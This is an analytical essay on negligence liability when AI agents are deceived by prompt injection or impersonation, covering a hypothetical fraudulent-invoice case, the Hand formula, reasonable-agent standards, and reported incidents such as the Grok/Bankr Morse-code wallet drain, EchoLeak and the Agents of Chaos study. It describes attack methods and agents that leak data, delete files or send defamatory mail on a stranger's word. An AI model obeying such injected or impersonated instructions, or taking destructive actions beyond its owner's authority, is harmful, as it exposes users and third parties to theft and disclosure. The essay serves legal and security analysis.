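# Standards of care for AI agents deceived by third-party attacks

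## Deceived AI agents and the law of negligence

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as email, a web browser or a payment account. Businesses use agents to answer customers, book travel and pay bills, often with no employee looking at each step. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) defines agents as automated systems that operate with minimal human oversight. This lack of oversight also makes agents worth deceiving, because an outsider who plants instructions in a web page, or writes to the agent under a supplier's name, may get money or data out of a firm before any person has read the message.

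If an outsider tricks an AI agent and disappears with the money, the victim bears the loss unless the law shifts it to someone else. The usual means of shifting it is negligence, the part of tort law under which people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls ordinary negligence the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. But negligence is a judgement about how people behaved, and in these cases the outsider deceived a piece of software.

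### How outsiders deceive an agent

A typical agent is built around a large language model, a program that continues a text by predicting the next token (a word or part of one). The software around the model assembles one long text for it to continue. This text contains the standing instructions of the business that runs the product, the user's request, and any material the agent's tools have fetched, such as emails, web pages and invoices. The model's continuation may include a call to a tool, for example to send a message or make a payment. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the task is finished.

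Trusted commands and a stranger's email reach the model in the same stream. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks, notes that the same layers of the model process all of it, with no hard architectural boundary between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form. Programmers largely solved that problem with "parameterised queries", which guarantee that the database never executes what arrives through the form. Language models have no equivalent, because inside them "there is only ever 'next token'". If a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant has hidden a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, the model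 may approve the application.

In a prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent will follow them as if they came from its user. The attacker doesn't need access to the system, only a way to get text into that material. The model may not follow a planted instruction, and *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. A detector can flag suspicious text without showing whether that text has taken control of what the agent does.

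Researchers disagree about how deep the weakness goes, though less than their papers' titles suggest. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, report that models do separate instructions from data internally, and build a defence that detects this separation at several depths of the network. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that map instructions and data into the same mathematical space, unless something outside that space enforces a division. These results are compatible because a defence can use a model's internal signal about which text is a command even though nobody can guarantee that the signal will survive an attacker who tries to disrupt it. OpenAI has reached the same practical conclusion about its own browser agent, writing that prompt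 injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The companies that sell agents therefore know that some risk remains after every precaution now available.

In impersonation, by contrast, the outsider poses to the agent as its user, a colleague, a supplier or another trusted party. The message need not contain anything that looks like an instruction to a machine; it can simply be false. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent this, because false data can corrupt the values an agent enters when it calls a tool. For example, if an agent that pays invoices takes account numbers from its correspondence, an impersonator can supply the wrong one.

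In practice the two methods have converged. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes prompt injection as a form of social engineering, which means tricking people rather than breaking machines, and compares it with phishing emails. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early attacks could be as simple as a direct command to AI agents written into a Wikipedia article. A later attack, which outside researchers reported to the company in 2025, posed as a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring and listed a request to pass on an employee's details among routine chores. It succeeded in half of the tests with one particular user request. Filters that sort incoming text into malicious and harmless don't usually catch attacks of this kind, according to OpenAI, because they now have to detect a lie, often without the context that would expose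 it. A company that sells agents has some interest in describing the attacks as hard to spot. But David C of the National Cyber Security Centre, which has no such product to defend, likewise warns customers to distrust any vendor who promises to "stop" prompt injection.

### The parties and the redirected invoice

Several businesses are usually involved when a deceived agent causes a loss. The developer builds the model. The deployer builds the model into a product or service and sets its tools, permissions and safeguards. The user is the person or firm on whose behalf the agent acts. One company can fill more than one of these roles, as OpenAI does when it sells ChatGPT directly to the public. Supply chains can also be longer. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists hosting providers alongside foundation model developers, application developers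 and enterprise users. The attacker is the outsider who deceives the agent. The victim is whoever suffers the loss, which is often the user but may be a stranger whose records the agent has disclosed.

A hypothetical case allows different arguments to be compared on the same facts. A wholesaler subscribes to a bookkeeping product that a software company has built on another company's model. The wholesaler is the user, the software company is the deployer and the model's maker is the developer. The product's agent reads the wholesaler's invoice mailbox, matches invoices to orders, updates suppliers' bank details and releases payments. A message arrives that appears to come from a regular supplier and gives new bank details. The agent updates the record and, when the next invoice falls due, pays 40,000 dollars into the new account. The account belongs to a fraudster, who empties it. The real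 supplier has delivered the goods and still wants its money.

How the message looked matters a great deal to most people's sense of who was at fault, so the example comes in three grades.

- **The crude fake.** The message comes from a free webmail address with no link to the supplier. It misspells the supplier's name, cites no invoice, and contains a block of text addressed to "the AI assistant" ordering it to overwrite the bank details and skip any checks. This is a prompt injection of the most basic sort, and a junior clerk would bin it.
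- **The imitated thread.** The attacker has got hold of earlier correspondence and registered a web domain one letter away from the supplier's. The message continues an existing conversation, quotes the right invoice number and copies the signature of the person who normally writes. It asks politely for the records to be updated. The only visible clues are the extra letter in the address and the fact that the details have changed at all.
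- **The hijacked mailbox.** The attacker has broken into the supplier's own email account and writes from there, in the real thread, about a real invoice. The address is genuine, so any check on the sender succeeds. Only the account number is wrong.

In the hijacked-mailbox case, the message itself may contain no sign of fraud. A supplier that really had changed banks could have sent the same words from the same address, so even a skilled reader could not tell the two apart. A check outside the message could expose the fraud, such as a telephone call to the supplier on a number already on file. OpenAI's comparison with detecting a lie fits this case better than it fits the company's own examples, most of which concern attempts to extract private information from a conversation, where the request itself can look odd.

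### The elements of negligence

A negligence claimant must prove each element of the claim on the balance of probabilities, meaning it is more likely true than not. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, lists the elements in American law as duty, breach, factual and proximate cause, and injury. Details vary between states and countries.

A negligence claim first requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care. Modern courts define this duty broadly for bodily injury and damage to property. According to a Lawfare analysis of frontier AI companies, the duty does not depend on a contract, and a company owes it to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. A developer could thus owe a duty to people it has never dealt with.

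Breach means a failure to take reasonable care. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law reproduced in H2O's *Breach of Duty*, lists the main factors as the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions against it. The test is objective, so courts compare the defendant with a reasonable person in the same position and make no allowance for the defendant's own limits. Choi gives the example of a newly licensed teenager, who must drive as carefully as everyone else, and applies the same logic to people who build AI systems. A hobbyist must know what a reasonably prudent builder would know, and following industry custom does not fully excuse a builder if the whole industry is lax. However, reasonable builders need not adopt research that is not yet established in practice.

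The bookkeeping product's maker could hardly claim not to know about prompt injection, which was named in 2022 and is the subject of published guidance from a national security agency. But a court would probably not blame it for leaving out a defence that Chen and colleagues described only in August 2026. Choi also doubts that a single standard of reasonableness suits a field whose methods are still unsettled, and suggests that the standard courts apply to doctors and lawyers may fit better. Under that standard, professionals are careless only if they depart from an established custom of practice, and where respectable schools of thought differ, they may follow any of them.

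The breach must also be a factual cause of the loss, which means the loss would not have happened without it. Suppose the deployer carelessly left out a filter for text addressed to AI assistants. In the crude fake case, the filter would have stopped the payment, so its absence caused the loss. In the hijacked mailbox case, the filter would have found nothing and the payment would have gone through anyway. The deployer is therefore liable for omitting the filter only in the first case, although it was equally careless in both.

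The scope-of-liability requirement, which many courts call proximate cause, bars liability for harm that is too remote or too unforeseeable. Choi expects developers to argue that they could not foresee malicious prompts, and answers that courts have sometimes treated hijackers as a foreseeable danger. The general nature of the harm must be foreseeable, but the precise way it happens matters little. Under the doctrine of superseding cause, a fraudster's crime can in some circumstances relieve an earlier careless party of all liability.

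The last element of negligence is damage. Risky conduct that harms nobody does not create liability, and the standard cases involve physical injury or property damage. The wholesaler has lost only money, and courts often decline to compensate financial loss in negligence without such harm.

### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to make "reasonable care" precise comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a barge that sank. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a New York pier after men from a tug had readjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it below the waterline, and it sank. The man employed to look after the barge had been away for twenty-one hours. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the man's absence counted against the barge's owner.

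Hand answered that no general rule was possible, because the owner's duty depended on three things that vary with time and place: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is careless if

B < P × L.

On a crowded wartime waterfront, with barges constantly moving in and out, it was fair to require someone aboard during working hours. Hand did not blame the absent man for the breakaway, since the tug's men would have ignored any protest from him. But the man would have found the leak, and the tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. So the owner recovered in full for the collision but bore a third of the further loss from the sinking.

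Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that the test Hand used differs somewhat from the version now common in economic writing. In that version, B is the cost of one particular precaution, and P times L is the expected loss it would avert.

Invented figures for the redirected invoice show how this works. Suppose a telephone call to confirm a change of bank details costs 15 dollars in staff time. Suppose also that one change request in every 1,000 is a fraud that would otherwise succeed and cost 40,000 dollars, and that the call would expose nine in ten of these frauds. The expected loss per request is 40 dollars, of which the call averts 36. Because the call costs less than the loss it averts, omitting it is careless. If only one request in 5,000 were fraudulent, the call would avert 7.20 dollars and omitting it would be reasonable.

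A more skilful attack changes this calculation by reducing the loss that some precautions would avert, while leaving others nearly as effective. A text filter that costs a few cents per message may be well worth having against crude fakes. It averts nothing against a hijacked mailbox, so P × L is zero for the filter and omitting it is not careless with respect to that loss, however cheap it was. The telephone call keeps most of its value against all three grades because it doesn't depend on anything in the message.

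The formula is less precise than it looks. Hand offered the algebra only to illustrate the idea, and the Restatement lists the same considerations as factors to weigh, with no arithmetic. Herbosch adds that the test is hard to apply to AI because the systems are complex and unpredictable, and a victim may be unable to tell whether harm came from poor development or from the ordinary imperfection of a good system. For deceived agents, P is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on how often attackers try and how they adapt.

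### The agent as a non-person

None of these rules can apply to the agent itself, because it owns nothing and no court can order it to pay. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, addressed the point in July 2026. According to SCL's summary, the taskforce's view is that AI has no legal personality, so it cannot owe duties or incur liability. For the same reason, the taskforce considers that no one is vicariously liable for what an AI system does, in the way an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs. The statement does not bind judges, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements.

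Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted laws against AI personhood between 2022 and 2024. Rost thinks such laws are too categorical, but recognises that many of their sponsors worry that companies will shift blame onto their software. California has addressed that worry more directly. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not plead that the system caused the harm autonomously, but may still contest causation and foreseeability and point to the fault of others. Choi reaches a similar result from general principles, arguing that a developer who releases a volatile system without proper controls probably remains responsible even if nobody could have predicted the specific harm.

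Calling an agent "negligent" has legal effect only if it tells a court something about a person or company that the court can order to pay. The agent's mistake may be evidence that the developer tested too little, that the deployer gave the agent too much authority over payments, or that the wholesaler ignored a warning. Lawmakers could also tie a company's liability more closely to the agent's behaviour. Ramakrishnan proposes that a model's clearly flawed behaviour should be enough for a claimant to put the question of the developer's carelessness to a jury, without further proof of what the developer did wrong. Such a rule would fit well where an agent obeyed the crude fake, but poorly where it paid on the word of a hijacked mailbox, because its reading of the message may not have been flawed.

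## Documented cases and who bore the loss

Most public information about deceived agents comes from company statements, security researchers, the press and one large experiment, and very little comes from courts. A judge hearing a negligence claim would want to know what the agent treated as true, how skilled the deception was, which safeguard was missing, who bore the loss, and whether anyone has sued or paid. Few cases have all five facts on the public record. In two widely reported thefts of 2026, from a wallet tied to the chatbot Grok and from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, most of the money came back or the company promised to replace it before any court had considered who was careless.

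### Grok and Bankr

Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, answers users publicly on X. Bankr is a separate service whose agent, Bankrbot, makes cryptocurrency transfers that people request in ordinary language, including in posts on X. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, so Grok's account had one too. In May 2026, Bankrbot sent 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to an attacker. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000, and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* values them at nearly $174,000 at the time of the transfer.

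The fullest account, CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet sent in morse code*, describes a post on X containing a payment request in Morse code. Grok translated it into plain English in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, and Bankrbot acted on the reply as if the wallet's holder had ordered the payment. A membership token in the wallet had already expanded the wallet's transfer powers. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker sent the token as a gift, but CryptoSlate says only that the attacker had identified one in the wallet.

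Grok may not have made a mistake in the ordinary sense, since it seems to have translated the message correctly. Bankrbot made the costly mistake of treating a stranger's words, repeated by Grok, as an instruction from the account holder. Checking the sender would not have exposed the problem, because the reply came from Grok's real account, just as a fraudster's email from a supplier's hijacked mailbox comes from the supplier's real address.

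Any assessment for a court of how much skill this attack took would be partly guesswork. Morse code is widely known, and anyone who decoded the post would have seen a request for money. But the attacker also had to work out that one company's agent would act on output from another company's chatbot, and perhaps that a gift would unlock larger transfers. The attacker later deleted the post, so CryptoSlate could not examine it, and its report mentions that the post may have used formatting tricks as well as Morse code.

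It is much clearer that a safeguard was missing. Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, said that an earlier version of the agent ignored all replies from Grok to stop one language model from passing injected instructions to another. Bankr then rewrote the agent and left the block out. The block may date from March 2025. OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025) reports that Bankrbot stopped responding to Grok that month, after Grok unintentionally launched a string of new tokens. The entry records no harm from the episode, which therefore looks more like a warning than an earlier theft.

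This history would hurt Bankr in a negligence claim. Bankr would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee an attack it had once built a defence against. Under the Hand formula, the burden of the precaution was also tiny, because Bankr had already written the block and only had to carry it over. The novelty of the Morse code doesn't change either point, since the old block ignored everything Grok posted.

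Other controls might also have stopped the payment. CryptoSlate reports that Bankr's documentation describes a read-only mode and lists of approved recipients, and that after the theft 0xDeployer directed users to existing account controls, including a switch that stops Bankr from acting on replies on X. BeInCrypto instead reports that Bankr introduced the switch in response to the theft. Even if the switch existed beforehand, it would have offered little protection, because somebody had to turn it on and, according to 0xDeployer, nobody at xAI administered the wallet.

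Bankr distanced itself somewhat from the loss, stating that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet" and that Bankr "doesn't custody it or hold keys". It attributed the transfer to a prompt injection that "got grok to issue a transfer instruction to Bankr". This is accurate but incomplete, because it describes the error as Grok's, while 0xDeployer's explanation of the rewrite describes an error by Bankr. Both could be true in law, since two careless companies can share responsibility for one loss.

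The attacker returned about 80% of the funds. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, calls the affair theft and says he offered to return the funds only after the community had obtained his personal details. The remaining 20% was still under discussion when the coverage appeared, and CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker was keeping some tokens as an informal "bug bounty", the reward companies pay people for reporting security flaws. Neither outlet mentions a lawsuit. It isn't obvious who would bring one, because the wallet's nominal holder was a chatbot's social media account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* also covers the theft, but qualifies nearly every step with "reportedly" or "allegedly".

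Bankr responded differently to a second theft two weeks later. MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System After Hacker Breaches 14 Crypto Wallets* reproduces a statement of 19 May in which Bankr said that an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets and that the company would reimburse "any and all lost funds". Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had probably exploited the trust between Grok and Bankrbot, and identified three addresses holding $440,000. If Yu is right, the stronger block that Bankr installed after the first theft didn't stop attackers from exploiting that trust. A second loss of this kind would be harder to defend in court than the first, even if the attacker's methods had improved.

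An agent can also give money away when nobody has deceived it. In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which ran its own crypto wallet, transferred a large holding of tokens to a stranger on X who had asked for a small sum. Its maker blamed lost memory, not deception, so the loss fell on the agent's own side and the question of an attacker's skill does not arise. A cap on the size of transfers would have limited both this loss and Grok's. A court would need the agent's logs in such a case, because if the law went easier on companies whose agents fell for sophisticated attacks, some would be tempted to describe a memory fault as an attack.

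### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about 6.3 billion dollars from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. According to Binance's incident report, published five days later, the hackers used one of the company's internal AI tools. The published facts don't support calling this the largest loss ever caused by a deceived agent.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the attack. In June an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked with whom. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, and put him through several rounds of interviews with a fake company. He then downloaded a coding test that contained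 malware. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and the internal AI tool to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers.

The attackers deceived the engineer. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (The Straits Times, 2026), which carries the Reuters account, also reports that they used the tool from a machine they already controlled. Neither account mentions planted instructions or a false message that the tool acted on. This suggests that the attackers took over the tool rather than deceived it. Someone could still call this impersonation, because the tool presumably received its commands as if the engineer had typed them. To settle the point, one would need to know what the attackers asked the tool to do, what permissions it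 had, and whether anything about the requests should have looked odd, none of which the press accounts report.

The case is more useful on the question of how skilled the deception was, because the people describing it disagree. In Binance's words, as quoted by Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, the approach to the engineer was "more advanced and deceptive than previously seen social engineering approaches". The attackers had won his trust partly by sharing a social media account with personal photographs and videos. But Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, told Reuters that experts and officials had warned for years about North Korean and other hackers who use phony job interviews. (The FBI blames a North Korean group for the theft, which North Korea denies.)

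In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, says the only new element was the use of the victim's own AI. He describes the rest as classic techniques: a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," he says. He doesn't think employees can reliably spot a fake interview, and recommends running unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be deleted afterwards. He says this "removes the entire attack", whether or not anyone has noticed something wrong.

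Binance and Segal could both be right, because a cheap, familiar precaution can defeat even an unusually convincing lure. Binance would look unlucky if a court asked only how good the lure was, but it would have more to explain if the court asked why a job applicant's coding test could run on a machine with a path to the company's wallets. Segal isn't disinterested either, since he sells a product for detecting suspicious activity on video calls, though his main advice here is to use something free.

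Constantin reports that Binance pledged to cover all customer losses and that about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that Binance had, by its own count, replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October. Customers who get their balances back have little reason to sue over them, so a theft of this size may never lead to a ruling on whether the exchange, or the maker of its AI tool, took reasonable care.

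### EchoLeak

Stolen data is harder to price than stolen tokens. The best-known workplace example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related topic, it could retrieve the email along with confidential files and send the files' contents to the outsider. The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email.

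The deception in this case took skill, because the researchers had to get past a filter that Microsoft had built to catch injected instructions, and then past separate restrictions on where Copilot's answers could send data. The underlying weakness was simpler. Copilot handled a stranger's email and the company's private files in the same stream of text. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers and said that no customer had been affected. With no loss, nobody had grounds to sue, so the best-documented attack of its kind doesn't show who would have paid.

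### Strangers and false owners in *Agents of Chaos*

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to six AI agents and trying to make them fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a free framework that connects a language model to messaging, memory and other tools. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, an email account, file storage, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands on its own virtual machine. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which the agents largely resisted.

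The agents did most of what strangers asked, as long as the request didn't look harmful. One researcher, who had no authority over an agent called Ash, complained of a technical problem, blamed Ash for a breach of privacy, said time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash handed over details of 124 messages, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher, and then the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, managed a mailbox in which the team had planted a fictional owner's bank details and Social Security number. Jarvis refused a direct request for the number, but when a stranger with an invented project and an urgent deadline asked for the body of the email, it supplied the whole text, including the number.

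In both leaks, the stranger told a story and asked for the information, without using hidden instructions. A human assistant who disclosed it would probably lose the job, and few people would call the pretext sophisticated.

A researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account number had not changed, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of its earlier suspicion and accepted the display name as proof of identity. It then deleted its memory and settings files and reassigned administrative access. In a later test, a researcher posing as Chris in the same way got Ash to email its contacts a defamatory warning about an invented person.

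The agent lacked a safeguard that would have been easy to add. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent account number into the agent's standing instructions so that it can check identity in any channel, though they warn that this works only on platforms that have such numbers. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one of them found the gap, so a tester who stopped early would have certified the agent as safe against this attack.

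Some attacks that looked more technical failed. An agent refused to pass on a fake system announcement containing instructions in an encoded block, ignored commands hidden in an image, and resisted more than fourteen variations on fake administrator tags. Agents also declined to forge an email's sender and to alter stored messages. Changing a display name worked where encoded payloads failed, which makes it hard to rank attacks by how elaborate they look. Some of the contrast may come from the models, since not all the agents ran on the same one.

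One of the successful defences was weak. A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claimed to be their real owner, and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents refused to believe it, and both confirmed their view by messaging that Discord account to ask whether it was genuine. An impostor in control of the account would have said yes. The bookkeeping agent in the redirected-invoice example would make the same error if it replied to the supplier's hijacked mailbox to ask whether the new bank details were correct.

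Another result from Doug and Mira may be the most relevant to a legal benchmark. The two agents ran on the same model and had the same owner, but when a researcher separately asked each to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. A court that compared Mira's conduct with that of "a comparable agent" could reach opposite conclusions depending on which run of the same software it looked at.

The losses were small and confined to the laboratory. In one case, an agent called Ash wiped its own email setup to protect a stranger's secret, and its owner reinstalled the software by hand. No one paid compensation. The paper leaves open whether the fault in such a case lies with the stranger, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the makers of the framework or the provider of the model. The agent can't be legally liable. The owners were both users and deployers, and they had given the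 agents unrestricted command access with no limits on their tools. A business that did this with real customer data would have trouble blaming the model alone.

### Gaps in the record

A court cannot use these cases to estimate how often agents are deceived. Shapira and colleagues set out to prove that certain failures exist, not to estimate their frequency, and did not record every failed attempt. The real incidents are also a skewed sample. Cryptocurrency thefts are conspicuous because transfers appear on public ledgers, and Grok's mistake was publicly visible on X. A wholesaler whose bookkeeping agent pays 40,000 dollars to a fraudster can keep the loss private and has some reason to do so. Without a count of attempts and unreported losses, nobody can estimate the probability of harm in the Hand formula from incident reports, and laboratory attack success rates are at best a partial substitute.

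There is also less evidence than the number of write-ups suggests. The accounts of the Grok theft rely heavily on the same posts by Bankr and its founder, and the OECD summary is machine-written. Nearly everything public about the Binance theft is based on Binance's own report. In both cases, the company that could be blamed for a missing safeguard is also the main source on how the attack worked. In litigation, the opposing party could demand the company's logs.

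Repayment is also a poor guide to liability. An exchange that wants to keep its customers may cover their losses whether or not it was careless, and a small software company that was clearly careless may have no money to pay. Lawsuits over agents that broke into outside systems offer little guidance, because no third party had deceived those agents. Judges therefore have to reason about a deceived agent largely by analogy, most obviously to a person, or another agent, in the same position.

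## Comparing the agent with a reasonable agent

If a human bookkeeper had paid the fraudster in the redirected-invoice example, a court would ask what a reasonable bookkeeper would have done with the same message. Some legal scholars want courts to ask a similar question about software. The software would still owe nothing, but its conduct would decide whether the company behind it has to pay. (Yao's "Reasonable Agent Standard" shares the name, but under it a court would examine the system's design.)

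### Judging the act instead of the design

*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) argues for this approach in detail. It focuses on self-driving cars, but its argument covers any machine that does a job a person could have done and works out for itself how to do it. The software that drives a taxi qualifies because a person could drive the taxi instead, but the taxi's engine does not. An agent that reads a mailbox and pays invoices would easily qualify. Abbott proposes that once the supplier shows that such a machine is safer on average than a person, courts should apply negligence to the machine's actions and the supplier should pay any judgment.

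The main reason for this comparison is what the victim is owed. Abbott argues that accident victims have a right to careful conduct however well the machine's makers designed it. A wholesaler that has lost 40,000 dollars bears the same loss even if the deployer tested the agent very well.

Proof should also be simpler, because a payment is one event with a log, while design decisions stretch over months and across several companies. Abbott gives the example of a driver travelling at forty miles per hour who hits a child who ran into the road 150 feet ahead. The claimant could show that the same model of car stops in about 100 feet under automated control, so the jury would not have to imagine what a sensible driver would have managed.

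Software agents can be tested in a similar way. An expert could give the fraudulent message to the same agent, or a competitor's, several hundred times and count how often it makes the payment. A bookkeeper couldn't be tested this way because they would remember the first attempt. The result would be a frequency, which is less clear-cut than a stopping distance. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, two agents on the same model gave opposite answers to the same request, so a court that wants to compare agents will usually have to compare rates.

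### Diamantis's combined rate

Diamantis (2025) proposes in *Reasonable AI* that an AI system is negligent if it causes injury more often than the combined rate for all actors, human and AI, who do the same kind of thing. He combines the two groups because negligence needs a comparison class and, in his view, AI has no clear one. Comparing AI only with people would set too low a bar, since AI can and should do better than people at many tasks. Comparing it only with other AI systems often wouldn't work either, because many fields have too few of them.

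Suppose that in one year human clerks handle 900,000 requests to change bank details and wrongly accept 450 frauds, or 5 per 10,000 requests. AI agents handle another 100,000 and wrongly accept 20, or 2 per 10,000. The combined rate for the pool is 4.7 per 10,000, so an agent with a rate of 3 meets the standard, although it is worse than the average agent. If agents later handle 900,000 requests and humans 100,000, at the same error rates, the combined rate falls to 2.3 and the agent with a rate of 3 fails. Diamantis counts this as an advantage, because the standard becomes stricter as good systems spread.

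A firm whose system beats the combined rate pays nothing, even for a terrible accident. Diamantis confirmed this in a 2024 interview, Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, when asked about a self-driving car that malfunctioned and killed someone. He wants firms to release every system that makes an activity safer overall, and no others. Among the harms AI already causes, he mentioned that people can trick chatbots into revealing sensitive information about others, so he evidently considers deceived systems part of the problem.

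Abbott and Diamantis would therefore disagree about an agent with an excellent record that obeys a crudely faked instruction. The deployer would not be liable under a test of the agent's record, because one mistake barely changes its error rate, but would be liable under a test of the act, because no reasonable bookkeeper would have done what the agent did.

Abbott would also have courts judge people by what a computer would have done, once computers are safer than people and practical to substitute for them. A wholesaler that kept human clerks might then be careless if a clerk paid an invoice that an agent would have stopped. The claimant would first have to show that automation was practical. It would not be if no suitable system existed, if the defendant couldn't get or afford one, or if some overriding interest, such as a rule requiring a human operator, prevented it.

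This makes people close to strictly liable for falling short of a machine, and Abbott accepts that. The law already treats people of below-average ability this way. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), the court refused to make allowance for a defendant of less than normal intelligence.

A court that compared AI agents only with one another would make an allowance for them that the law has refused to people since *Vaughan* in 1837. A language model's vulnerability to planted instructions is innate, but so was the defendant's poor judgment in that case. Comparing agents with the combined pool of people and AI agents avoids this allowance as long as enough people remain in the pool.

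Whether this test benefits companies depends on the liability rule it replaces. Abbott assumes that suppliers are probably strictly liable at present for injuries caused by machines, so a negligence test would reduce their liability. If the current rule is ordinary negligence, as Ramakrishnan believes it is for AI developers, the test could increase their liability, because a company that had taken every sensible precaution would still be liable when its agent did worse than average.

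### The duty that human agents already owe

The law has long judged people who act for others by comparing them with their peers. Section 8.08 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency covers brokers, property managers and others who act on behalf of a "principal". DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* quotes its standard as the "care, competence, and diligence normally exercised by agents in similar circumstances". Courts hold agents to any special skill they claim, and the parties may agree to raise or lower the standard.

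These rules would apply readily to the redirected invoice. A deployer that advertised expert fraud detection could hardly argue in its defence that ordinary bookkeepers miss such frauds, though its subscription terms might have lowered the standard. The attacker's skill could also count among the "similar circumstances", since a bookkeeper deceived by a practised impostor is in a different position from one deceived by a clumsy one. DeMott notes that the rule against recovering purely financial loss in tort does not bar a principal's claim where the agent's duty exists independently of the contract, an exception the wholesaler would need.

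Section 2.02 of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, also bears on prompt injection in particular. It requires an agent who doesn't know what the principal meant to interpret instructions as "a reasonable person in the agent's position" would, in light of the context. An injected agent makes the more basic mistake of taking a stranger's words for its principal's, but the context should have helped there too. A human bookkeeper who found an order to skip the usual checks in a supplier's email would know that suppliers don't give such orders.

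All this applies to AI only by analogy. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between one "person" and another, which leaves AI out. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, argues that the analogy fails for a deeper reason. Licensing exams, malpractice cases, professional codes, peer review and insurers who price mistakes define what a reasonable broker or surgeon is. AI agents have no such institutions. Developers use benchmarks to rank models, but a court can't tell from a high score how much failure is acceptable.

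Diamantis answers that last point by setting the acceptable level at the activity's current record. His answer works less well against another of Cheong and colleagues' objections, that agents' competence varies from run to run and their worst failures look nothing like those of a competent person on a bad day. A simple count of incidents would treat the wiped email setup in *Agents of Chaos* as equal to a misfiled letter. A court could fix this fairly easily for payments by comparing dollars lost per million dollars paid, but the fix is harder for leaked records.

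### A benchmark for each grade of attack

Abbott and Diamantis most often use car accidents as examples, but hazards such as ice on the road aren't placed to exploit a particular driver's habits. Attackers choose how to deceive an agent partly based on how it behaves, and some are much better at this than others. An overall failure rate therefore reflects both the agent's quality and its attackers' skill.

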